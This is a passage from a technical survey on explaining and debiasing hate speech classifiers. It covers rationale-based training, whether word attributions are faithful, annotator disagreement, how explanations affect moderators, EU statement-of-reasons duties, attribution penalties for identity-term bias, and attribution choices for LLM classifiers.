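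Both measures need a rule for how many words to highlight, and Mathew and colleagues used the five highest-scoring words. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids this choice by combining the results for every possible cut-off. It is 1 if every word that people highlighted ranks above all the others. Judging from the average lengths above, five random words would have a token F1 of about 0.22, and a random ranking would have an AUPRC of roughly 0.23.

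### Three qualities that come apart

Mathew and colleagues also used the highlights for training. They averaged the annotators' highlights for each post, converted the averages into target weights that add up to 1, and penalised the network when its attention weights differed from the targets. For normal posts, every word had the same target weight.

The table compares networks with and without this training. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the removal tests described earlier, and lower sufficiency is better.

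| Classifier and scoring method | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, attention | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network trained on rationales, attention | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, attention | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT trained on rationales, attention | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
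| BERT, LIME | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained on rationales, LIME | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The words highlighted by the recurrent network trained on rationales match the words people chose best on all three overlap measures, but the network is 6.9 points less accurate than BERT with the same kind of training. Someone who picked a classifier because its highlights looked sensible would therefore get one of the less accurate ones.

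For BERT, training on rationales raised accuracy from 0.690 to 0.698. That is about 15 posts in a test set of roughly 1,900, so it could be chance. The attention weights matched people's highlights less well than before, with token F1 falling from 0.497 to 0.411. Sufficiency worsened from 0.057 to 0.160, so the words with the most attention supported the prediction less well alone. When words were scored with LIME instead of attention, the same training improved the results of both removal tests, so whether it made BERT's explanations more faithful depends on the scoring method.

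Oddly, training attention to match people's highlights made the match worse. Kim, Lee and Sohn point out in *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (2022) that if people highlight most of a hateful post, its target weights are almost as even as those of a normal post, so BERT can learn little from them. Mathew and colleagues also chose the strength of the attention penalty by how well the network classified posts rather than how well its attention matched the highlights.

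### Later ways of training on rationales

Kim and colleagues' method, masked rationale prediction, first trains BERT on the highlights. BERT receives a post with labels showing whether people highlighted each word, but some of the labels are hidden, and it has to predict them. It then learns to classify posts without seeing any highlights.

This raised BERT's accuracy from 0.690 to 0.704, but token F1 for its attention weights rose only from 0.497 to 0.504. The clearest gain was in separating abusive posts about a particular group from normal posts that don't mention the group, where the combined AUC for ten groups rose from 0.757 to 0.854. But a control model that had been trained to fill in missing words, without any highlights, reached 0.809, so about half of the gain may have come from the extra training alone.

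Supervised rational attention, which Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trains just one of BERT's 144 attention mechanisms to match people. The training procedure minimises

classification loss + α × average of (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the attention weight of word i, and rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators highlighted the word and 0 otherwise. The second part applies only to hateful and offensive posts with highlights. It is smallest when the mechanism divides its attention equally among the highlighted words.

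Raising α from 0 to 100 increased token F1 from 0.122 to 0.678, while accuracy stayed between 0.674 and 0.700. The starting value is low because it comes from one untrained mechanism in a middle layer. The improvement is much smaller compared with the 0.497 that Mathew and colleagues got from BERT's last layer, because token F1 was 0.651 at the setting Eilertsen and colleagues recommend. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) adapts the method to highlights in which experts marked moral concerns such as harm and fairness.

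### Why a good match proves little

Eilertsen and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the classifier learned to focus on the same evidence as people. Alternatively, the training may have taught one attention mechanism to reproduce people's highlights while the decision continued to depend on the other 143. They got similar results whichever mechanism they trained in layers 6 to 11, which fits the second interpretation.

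The removal tests don't show whether the trained mechanism contributes to the classifier's predictions. Comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly below the 0.447 for ordinary BERT, while sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013. But people often highlight slurs, and if the classifier relies on slurs anyway, keeping only those words will preserve its prediction whether or not the mechanism contributes. Switching off the mechanism and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

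One of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples suggests that the trained attention mechanism may simply find the words that people highlight in hateful and offensive posts, whatever label the classifier gives. Their classifier correctly labelled "That's my n\*gga right there!" as not offensive, and the mechanism gave 99% of its attention to the slur. They suggest that this kind of attention may help a classifier distinguish friendly from hostile uses. But the slur is an odd reason for calling a post harmless, and the mechanism learned only from highlights in hateful and offensive posts.

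Suppose people highlight "hate" and "women" in "I hate women". An explanation that highlights the same two words has a token F1 of 1 for both of the invented classifiers, A and B. It explains A well, because A needs both words, but it is misleading about B, which labels almost any mention of women hateful. A more accurate explanation of B would highlight only "women" and have a token F1 of 0.67. Someone choosing a scoring method by token F1 would therefore prefer the one that hides B's bias.

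A mismatch can therefore be useful. If a classifier relies on "#football", an explanation that highlights the hashtag has a token F1 of zero because it correctly shows a fault that the developer needs to fix. The explanation could also be wrong, so the developer should first replace the hashtag and see whether the prediction changes. Training the attention weights to match people's reasons before this test could hide the fault without fixing it.

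Some systems add words to the explanation that did not come from the classifier. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), Rehman, Kasu and colleagues train classifiers for Hindi, Telugu and English, first on people's highlights and then on the classifier's own word scores. The final explanation combines the classifier's top words with words that a separate language model, Llama 3.1, labels as hateful. This may help a reader see what is wrong with a post, but the words that come only from Llama are not evidence of how the classifier made its decision.

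If other tests have shown that a highlight is faithful, a good match with human rationales is still evidence that the classifier uses relevant words. Even then, the classifier may combine those words differently from people, for instance by ignoring a negation.

### When annotators highlight different words

People also disagree about which words matter. Muscato and colleagues measured agreement in HateXplain on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. Two experts annotated a dataset of Portuguese-language Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, and their agreement was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights.

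The average IOU between HateXplain annotators was only 0.35, so they agreed on about a third of the words that any of them highlighted. If this is an average over pairs of people, it corresponds to a token F1 of at most about 0.52, because for two sets of words

token F1 = 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU)

The attention weights of ordinary BERT, with a token F1 of 0.497, matched people's highlights about as well as people matched each other's. This comparison is rough, because researchers compare BERT with the annotators' combined highlights, which are probably easier to match than one person's. Still, it suggests that a token F1 of 1 is not a sensible goal.

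Annotators can highlight different words because they read a post differently. One HateXplain post calls supporters of illegal immigration and "islamic culture refugees" idiots. Two annotators labelled it hateful and highlighted words such as "illegal", "immigration" and "islamic". The third labelled it offensive and also highlighted "refugees" and "idiot". A majority vote would discard "idiot", even though it may explain why the third annotator saw an insult to political opponents rather than hate speech.

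Muscato and colleagues trained BERT on the share of annotators who chose each label and each word, instead of on majority votes. In the version of supervised rational attention that best matched the annotators' words, this raised token F1 from 0.651 to 0.681 and AUPRC from 0.753 to 0.798. Accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.684, but the predicted probabilities came closer to the split among annotators. On the Portuguese data, where the experts agreed more, the same change lowered token F1 from 0.745 to 0.655. The majority-vote figures are Eilertsen and colleagues' averages over five training runs, but Muscato and colleagues trained each new version only once, so small differences could be chance.

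Rehman and colleagues instead tried to increase agreement. Their annotators initially agreed 61% to 80% of the time, so the researchers held more guidance sessions and had them highlight the posts again. Agreement beyond chance then reached 0.81 to 0.85. This gives a classifier more consistent examples, but some of the consistency comes from the guidance rather than from the annotators' own reasons.

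The better approach depends on what the highlights are for. A platform that enforces one written policy has to make a single decision about each post, so it makes sense to train annotators to apply that policy in the same way. A researcher who wants to know how different people understand a post would lose information by training annotators this way.

### Do highlights help people make decisions?

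Explanations could help moderators even if they don't match the words that annotators highlight. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested this with 480 crowd workers in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. The workers predicted what share of people would consider a Wikipedia comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers included many comments that the classifier had got wrong to see whether highlights would help people overrule it.

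The highlights did not help workers choose the right range. Workers were correct 54.4% of the time without any help, 51.4% with highlights, 52.5% with the classifier's prediction, and 52.4% with both. None of these differences was statistically significant. Highlights from a simple word-count model did about as well as those from the neural network.

The highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. When workers saw no prediction, highlights raised the share of answers that underestimated toxicity from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the share that overestimated it from 17.9% to 13.3%. The network usually highlighted nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so the lack of highlights may have reassured people. When workers also saw the prediction, highlights cut the average time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds. A platform might welcome the faster decisions and not notice that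 its moderators had become more lenient.

Professional moderators may benefit more from explanations that connect the words to a rule. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third had a general description of the rule, and a third had labelled phrases. For example, the labels for "immigrants are parasites" would mark "immigrants" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

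The general descriptions made no difference to speed. The labelled phrases saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which at the moderators' average speed is about 16 more posts an hour. Accuracy did not change significantly. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster. Three became slower, and all three had seen the labelled phrases in the first round, when they were still getting used to the task. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the labelled phrases.

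This is good evidence for the format but not for word scores. The explanations came from human annotators, and the researchers made about 10% of them wrong to imitate a fallible system. The best model then available for producing such explanations had an F1 of only 53%. A word score doesn't show whether "immigrants" is the target or the insult, so a developer would need another model to add those labels.

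Written explanations can also state what a post implies. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) showed people descriptions of the social bias a post implied. On difficult toxic examples, machine-written descriptions improved people's judgements by 2.4% and expert-written ones by 7.2%. The more than 450 participants were crowdworkers, so professional moderators might respond differently.

Yifan Wang et al. asked whether explanations help people notice bias in the classifier. Annotators saw word scores for 48 comments that mentioned race. They rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how much the prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The researchers then compared the bias ratings with how much the prediction changed when they swapped the racial group mentioned in the comment.

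| Scoring method | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | Correlation of bias ratings with the effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 3.179 | 0.123 |
| Occlusion, without sign | 2.920 | 0.433 |
| Occlusion, with sign | 2.780 | 0.342 |
| KernelSHAP | 2.518 | 0.254 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 2.439 | −0.078 |
| Attention | 2.256 | 0.402 |

The explanations that people found easiest to understand were among the least helpful for spotting bias. Attention got the lowest rating but did almost as well as the best method. People also did better with occlusion scores when the display left out the sign, and four of the six annotators said that displays without signs made bias easier to detect. The study is too small to rank the methods, but it gives developers a reason to test whether an explanation helps with a particular task instead of asking users whether they like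 it.

### The legal duty to give reasons

When a platform removes a post, the person who posted it needs to understand the decision well enough to challenge it. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give that person a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain, and the table compares these requirements with what highlighted words can provide.

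| Required information | Contribution of highlighted words |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | None |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | The relevant words, if the highlight is faithful |
| Any use of automated means | None |
| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | At most, the words to which the rule applies |
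| How to challenge the decision | None |

Highlighted words alone would therefore not meet the duty. Highlighting "Muslims" and "rats" in the invented post does not tell its author which rule the post broke. A statement could instead say: "We removed your post because it compares Muslims to rats. Our hate speech policy bans comparing religious groups to animals. An automated system found and removed the post. You can appeal using the form below." The highlights could support the first sentence of this statement, but the rest has to come from another source.

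A platform can probably also meet the duty without word scores, because none of the listed items requires it to describe the classifier's internal calculations. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that platforms must disclose whether they used automated means to detect the content or to make the decision. If a classifier only selects a post for review and a moderator then removes it, the statement should give the moderator's reasons, which may be unrelated to the words that influenced the classifier.

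The law also requires statements to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, note that there is no benchmark for this standard, so platforms largely decide for themselves how much detail to give. They cite a study which estimated that more than 99.8% of the statements in the EU's public database refer to a breach of the platform's own terms rather than a law, and which found that the free-text explanations were often formulaic. The database leaves out the posts for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check whether a stated reason fits. Many of these explanations would be more specific if the notice sent to the user pointed to the relevant words in the post.

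Another EU law, the Artificial Intelligence Act, gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. According to *Record Sufficiency*, this right covers only certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, so a platform cannot assume that it applies to every removed post.

*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) tries to generate the missing explanation automatically. It combines a language model with lists of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek that describe both the harmful and the harmless meanings of each term. For example, the Greek word "αδελφή" can mean "sister" or "nun", or be a derogatory term for a gay man. Highlighting the word would not show which meaning the system inferred, but a written reason can. In a human evaluation, the system did better than language models without the lists.

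An inaccurate explanation can damage an appeal. If the notice highlights a slur but the classifier flagged the post because of the author's dialect, the author may use the appeal to defend the slur and never learn that the dialect was the problem.

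## Using word scores to find and reduce bias

Developers can use word scores to repair a classifier as well as to examine it. If "Muslims" has a high score in harmless posts, they can retrain the classifier with a penalty for relying on that word. They then must check whether the classifier has become fairer or only produces lower scores for the word.

### Penalising high scores for identity terms

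Kennedy and colleagues tried this in 2020 with BERT and SOC, the method that masks a word among many different neighbouring words. They first trained a word-count model on posts from Gab and picked 25 identity terms from the words with the largest weights, including "muslim", "jews", "black", "gay" and "women". When they fine-tuned BERT, they minimised

classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is the SOC score of an identity term w, the sum runs over the identity terms in a post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the scores are squared, one large score adds more to the penalty than several small ones, and negative scores add as much as positive ones.

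The invented classifiers A and B show why the scoring method matters. The word "women" has the same occlusion score in both, so a penalty on occlusion scores would be equal for the two. Its SOC score is 0.13 in A and about 0.75 in B, so the penalty on squared SOC scores is about 33 times as large for B, the biased classifier. Classifier A can keep using "women" in combination with "hate" with only a small penalty.

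The Gab training set had 24,353 posts, 2,027 of them hateful. To look for false positives, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the 25 terms in balanced numbers. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted every "hateful" label as a mistake. For example, ordinary BERT flagged a sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans that used the phrase "black against black".

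A classifier that never labelled anything as hateful would get 100% on the articles, so the table also gives results on Gab test posts. The figures are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations for two of the columns.

| Classifier | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Accuracy on Times articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 66.8 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| BERT, identity terms deleted | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 60.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
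| BERT, occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 69.7 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| BERT, SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 69.0 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
| BERT, SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 69.4 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

Ordinary BERT flagged about 2,800 of the 12,500 articles. Deleting the identity terms from all posts cut this to about 1,300, but the classifier then missed more hate speech because the text no longer showed whom a post attacked. The strong SOC penalty reduced the false alarms to about 1,200 and lowered F1 by 1.2 points, compared with 4.5 points for deleting the terms. With the weak penalty, F1 was slightly higher than for ordinary BERT, but the classifier still flagged about 2,100 articles.

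Whoever sets α therefore has to decide how much performance on Gab to give up for fewer false alarms on news articles. The strong penalty didn't reduce false alarms on Gab, where the share of flagged posts that were really hateful fell from 69.9% to 64.3%. The weak penalty's gain in F1 is small compared with the variation between training runs, but the strong penalty's improvement on the Times articles is much larger than that variation.

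The penalty also changed which words had the highest average scores. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places, while "poisoned", "rotting" and "infection" entered the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier had learned to use dehumanising language. But "stayed", "ought" and "alive", which have no obvious connection to hate speech, also entered the top 20.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments, largely with the original code. Their Gab results were mostly lower than the original ones, with an F1 of 60.1 and a Times accuracy of 70.5 for ordinary BERT. The weak SOC penalty still helped, raising these to 64.2 and 74.6. They report that they could not reproduce the claim that the penalty's main advantage over deleting the terms is higher recall, but their own averages support it, with a recall difference of 10 points compared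 with 9 in the original.

The results for Stormfront were less consistent. In the original experiment, the strong penalty raised accuracy on the Times articles from 92.3 to 95.4 percent, but in the rerun accuracy fell from 91.9 to 90.9 percent. Purohit and colleagues say they did not have time to repeat the SOC runs often enough for a detailed comparison.

A year before Kennedy and colleagues, Liu and Avci penalised Integrated Gradients scores in a convolutional network trained on Wikipedia comments (*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, 2019). Without the penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. With it, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. Accuracy on ordinary comments did not fall, but training took 30 minutes instead of one. As Liu and Avci acknowledge, the penalty discourages the classifier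 from using an identity term even when the term is itself the insult, a drawback of any such penalty.

### Doing without a word list

A penalty based on a list of words may not protect groups missing from the list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested this by removing "women" and "woman" from the list for the SOC penalty and training BERT on tweets labelled for misogyny. They measured how well the model separated hateful from harmless template sentences containing the same identity term. The average AUC was 0.781 with the full list and 0.686 without the two words, below the 0.710 for BERT with no penalty.

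Their alternative penalises narrow attention for every token. For token i, the entropy of its attention weights is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. In a text of four tokens, a token that divides its attention equally has an entropy of 1.39, while one that gives 97% of its attention to itself has an entropy of 0.17. (In the actual method, an extra rescaling of the weights brings such values closer together.) Training minimises

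classification loss − α × Σ (average entropy in each layer)

so BERT has an incentive to build its representation of every token from a wider context. The hope is that no single word then dominates the decision, whether or not anyone thought to put it on a list.

The table gives the same AUC for three datasets of tweets.

| Dataset | BERT | SOC penalty | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.801 |
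| Misogyny, Italian | 0.473 | 0.455 | 0.486 |
| Hate against various groups, English | 0.694 | 0.562 | 0.743 |

The entropy penalty did best on each dataset, but on the Italian sentences every classifier did slightly worse than guessing. On real test tweets from the third dataset, F1 for the hateful class rose from 70.1 to 91.9. However, 88% of those tweets are hateful, so labelling all of them hateful would have given an F1 of about 93.6.

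Developers can also use attention entropy to find suspicious words in a classifier trained without the penalty. In the English misogyny data, the words with the lowest average entropy included several slurs, but also "girls", "shut" and "trying". Attanasio and colleagues recommend using this list as a starting point for debugging and warn against treating it as complete.

Another approach is to compile the list from the classifier's own mistakes. Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, do this while BERT is training on Gab posts. At regular intervals, a program calculates for each word

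false positive share = harmless posts with the word that BERT labels hateful / all posts with the word

If a word's false positive share exceeds 0.65 in at least seven of the last ten checks, the word becomes a candidate. The program then calculates SOC scores for the candidates and keeps those above 0.45. The first step leaves only about 0.2% of the vocabulary to score. The second is necessary because a harmless word can have a high false positive share just by often appearing next to the word that causes the errors.

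The list is final after 1,000 training steps. For the next 1,000 steps, training penalizes the SOC scores of the listed words, but only in posts that BERT gets wrong. The last 1,000 steps have no penalty.

The list contained 12 of Kennedy and colleagues' 25 terms, and others that they had left out, such as "immigrants", "african" and "communist". BERT relied on "homosexual" and "transgender" too, but the list missed them because most of the Gab posts in which it did so were hateful. The same reliance could cause many false alarms on a platform where people use these words harmlessly, so missing such words is a serious weakness of a method that looks only at mistakes in the training data.

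In this experiment, F1 was 48.6 for ordinary BERT, 44.9 with Kennedy and colleagues' fixed list and 48.0 with the automatic list. These values are lower than those in the original study partly because only 10% of the test posts were hateful, compared with 23% in the original. But the fixed list lowered F1 by 3.7 points at the same strength, α = 0.1, that had slightly raised it in the original study, so even a weak penalty may reduce F1.

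Cai and colleagues also found that penalising one word affected related ones. When they penalised "muslims" and "islam", the score of "islamic" fell too, probably because BERT represents the words similarly. This effect can make up for gaps in the list of penalised words, but it might also weaken the classifier's response to words it should use, such as a slur for the same group.

### Finding biased predictions

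The studies so far each tested one or two ways of scoring words. Yifan Wang et al. compared 16, using comments from two collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. The comments mentioned race (Black or white people), gender (women or men) or religion (Christians, Muslims or Jews), and the researchers left out comments containing slurs for these groups. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and prompted three small language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to label the comments as toxic or not.

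Of the 16 variants, three use attention, two use occlusion (with and without the sign of the score), and one is KernelSHAP. Plain gradients, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT each appear twice, once with the mean and once with the L2 norm. The last two are DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the layers of an encoder, and Progressive Inference, which works only with language models.

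To measure bias in a single prediction, they swapped the group named in the comment:

individual unfairness = | f(comment) − average of f(comment with each other group) |

where f is the probability of the label that the classifier gave the original comment. If a comment about Black people gets a 0.80 probability of being toxic, and 0.74 when it names white people, its individual unfairness is 6 percentage points. The average for race on Civil Comments was 3.2 points for BERT and 2.6 for Qwen3-4B.

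The researchers then checked whether the identity term had a large word score in the unfair predictions. The table gives the correlation for race on Civil Comments and each method's comprehensiveness, one of the removal tests for faithfulness, in percentage points.

| Scoring method | BERT: correlation | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
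| Occlusion, without sign | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion, with sign | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | not tested | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |

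Yifan Wang et al. conclude that the better methods detect biased predictions effectively. That seems justified for BERT, where a correlation of 0.66 means that the scores account for about 44% of the variation in unfairness. This is enough to help an auditor decide which comments to look at first. The best result for Qwen3-4B, 0.32, accounts for only about 10%, so an auditor who relied on the scores would miss many unfair predictions.

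The figures may also slightly overstate how well the methods work. The researchers calculated a correlation for each combination of group and predicted label and averaged the absolute values, so a correlation in the wrong direction for some groups would still count in a method's favor. For the best methods, however, nearly all of the individual correlations were statistically significant.

Faithfulness did not predict which methods would succeed. DecompX had the best comprehensiveness on BERT but only a middling correlation, while occlusion without its sign had almost the worst comprehensiveness and the best correlation. Yifan Wang et al. point out that the removal tests involve all the words in a comment, whereas only the identity terms matter here, and that masking a word is different from swapping it. Ignoring the sign probably contributes too, because the top words can then include some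 that count against the label, and removing those may not lower the probability. But individual unfairness is itself an absolute value, so the scores don't need a sign to correlate with it.

A swap measures unfairness directly instead of estimating it from word scores, and for two racial groups it takes one extra run of the classifier, the same as occluding a single identity term. Word scores are more useful when a sensible swap is hard to write, such as in a comment about a historical event that involved a particular group. They also seem to work with an incomplete list of terms. Using only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", instead of 222 words for each gender, made little difference to the correlations.

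### Asking a language model instead

A simpler way to look for bias would be to ask a language model. Yifan Wang et al. had Qwen3-4B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B judge 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes had influenced the prediction. In the other, they asked for the five most influential words and counted the prediction as biased if these included an identity term. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the largest gradient scores for identity terms.

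| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness if flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, L2 norm, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged few of its own predictions, and those it flagged were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the gradient scores flagged five times as many predictions as it did, and those were even more unfair on average. The predictions that the gradient scores did not flag had almost no unfairness, so the scores look more useful than the correlation of 0.32 suggests. Both language models are weak by late 2026 standards, so a current model might do better.

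### Choosing the fairest classifier

A developer with several versions of a classifier might want to pick the one with the lowest scores for identity terms. Yifan Wang et al. tested this approach with seven versions each of BERT and RoBERTa and four prompts for each language model. Most of the versions used an established method of reducing bias. For each version, they averaged the absolute scores of the identity terms on 200 or 500 validation comments. They then checked whether ranking the versions by this average matched ranking them by average individual unfairness on separate test comments.

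Some scoring methods ranked the versions well for one kind of bias, but none did so consistently. Measuring individual unfairness on the validation comments worked better, and for the language models it put all four prompts in the right order. Since it also usually takes less computation than scoring words, there is little reason to choose a classifier by its word scores.

Word scores help within one classifier, but the researchers suggest that they fail for comparing versions of a classifier, because methods for reducing bias can also change how the scores behave. If "Muslims" scores 0.20 in two versions, swapping the word may change the output a lot in one and only a little in the other. Comparing two comments scored with the same version avoids this problem.

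Neither approach could predict differences in error rates between groups. Even when the researchers measured these differences directly on the validation comments, the ranking matched the test results no better than chance. Validation sets of a few hundred comments may be too small for predicting these differences.

### Using the scores in training

Yifan Wang et al. also trained classifiers with penalties based on several kinds of word score. They chose α by a combination of accuracy and fairness, separately for each fairness measure, so the improvements they report may not all occur in a single classifier. The penalties consistently reduced the differences between groups in how often the classifiers missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy. Attention and the L2 version of input times gradient gave the most dependable results.

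In BERT, a penalty on Integrated Gradients can reduce one disparity but make other measures worse. For race, the disparity in missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. The disparity in false positives rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when the researchers chose α to keep that disparity low.

The established methods had similar problems. The attention entropy penalty reduced individual unfairness in six of the 12 comparisons on Jigsaw, but in at most two of 12 on Civil Comments. The most reliable method was to add copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped. On Civil Comments, this reduced BERT's individual unfairness for race from 3.2 to 0.5 points. A penalty on input times gradient reduced it only to 1.5 or 2.8, depending on the version.

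Combining the two methods brought individual unfairness as low as 0.001 points. But Yifan Wang et al. don't report the accuracy of the combined versions, and a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would have no individual unfairness at all.

### Why a low score does not prove fairness

Penalizing word scores trains the classifier to produce low scores, so low scores afterwards are weak evidence that the classifier has become fair. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* with a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained it with a penalty on the influence of the person's sex, which reduced the score for sex to zero. But more than 98% of the predictions stayed the same, and the gap between men's and women's average predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

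The model had switched to other features that reveal a person's sex. The scores for marital status and relationship (husband or wife, for example) contributed more to the gap than before. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls this "correlation laundering", because the discrimination remains but seems to come from neutral features. Many such features are available to a hate speech classifier. If a penalty stops it from relying on "Muslims", it could rely on "mosque", "hijab" or "Ramadan" and still flag harmless posts about Muslims.

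Yifan Wang et al. are more optimistic about detecting bias after such training. They again compared the scores of identity terms with individual unfairness, this time in BERT classifiers trained with penalties on word scores. Occlusion and most of the L2 scores still helped find the more unfair predictions, while attention became much less useful, especially if the penalty had used attention. An auditor should therefore use a different scoring method from the one used in training. This is consistent with the census result, since scores can be very low overall and still be a little higher for the most unfair predictions. Individual unfairness also can't reveal a bias that works through words that nobody swaps.

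A better test of the retrained classifier is to swap identity terms in posts that were not used to train it or to choose α, and compare the outputs. This measures the effect of the group's name directly, without relying on a scoring method that the training may have distorted. It can also reveal differences that overall accuracy does not show. The four language models that Wenchang Wang and Song tested all had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95. Yet changing only the group changed the label in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview and 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, compared with 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

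The swap has to include words that hint at the group. If "Muslims" becomes "Christians" but "mosque" stays, a classifier that relies on "mosque" will give both versions a similar score and appear fair. The census model would pass a test that changed only the entry for sex. Because nobody can list every hint, developers also need to compare error rates on real, labelled posts about each group. Both tests are necessary because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. After BERT was trained on swapped copies, its individual unfairness for race was very low, but the disparity in missed toxic comments had risen from 10.0 to 18.5 points and the disparity in false positives from 0.5 to 5.9.

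The test posts should include hateful ones, since a classifier can treat all groups equally by ignoring which group a post mentions. Liu and Avci trained one network with every identity term replaced by the same token. On template sentences, its error rates were identical for all groups because it could not tell them apart. But its F1 fell from 72.8 to 60.7 on ordinary comments, and from 69.2 to 52.8 on comments that contained identity terms.

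## Explaining large language models used as classifiers

BERT receives only the post it has to classify, while a prompted language model also receives instructions and often a definition of hate speech and some examples. One prompt in *To Jev or Not?* (2026) asks only for "hate" or "non-hate". Another starts with a dataset's definition and adds that "non-hate" may include offensive language. The model processes these additions together with the post, so any of them can affect the label.

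According to Girón and colleagues, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that adding or removing parts of a definition can substantially change a model's predictions. Repeating the same prompt three times mostly gave the same answers, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the change.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the model's own output also becomes part of its input. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, the model has to label a tweet for offensive language first and then for hate speech. Once it has written "offensive", it may be more or less likely to write "hate speech". If the model has to give a reason before the label, the reason can influence the label in the same way.

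### Five choices behind a word score

Nguyen argues that word scores for a large language model used as a classifier have no fixed meaning until someone specifies what they measure. Doing so requires five choices, shown here for a moderation prompt.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| The number to explain | The log-probability of the label |
| What stays fixed | The instructions and the reason the model has already written |
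| The output to explain | The word "hate", not the reason before it |
| How the model generates text | One token at a time, reason first |
| What can receive a score | Only the words of the post |

To show that the choices matter, Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, answer 120 general knowledge questions in up to 16 tokens each, and scored the tokens with Integrated Gradients. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier tokens got 29% of the total, the question 25%, the standing instructions 10%, and tokens that only mark the format 36%. When Nguyen held the model's own tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, almost half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed.

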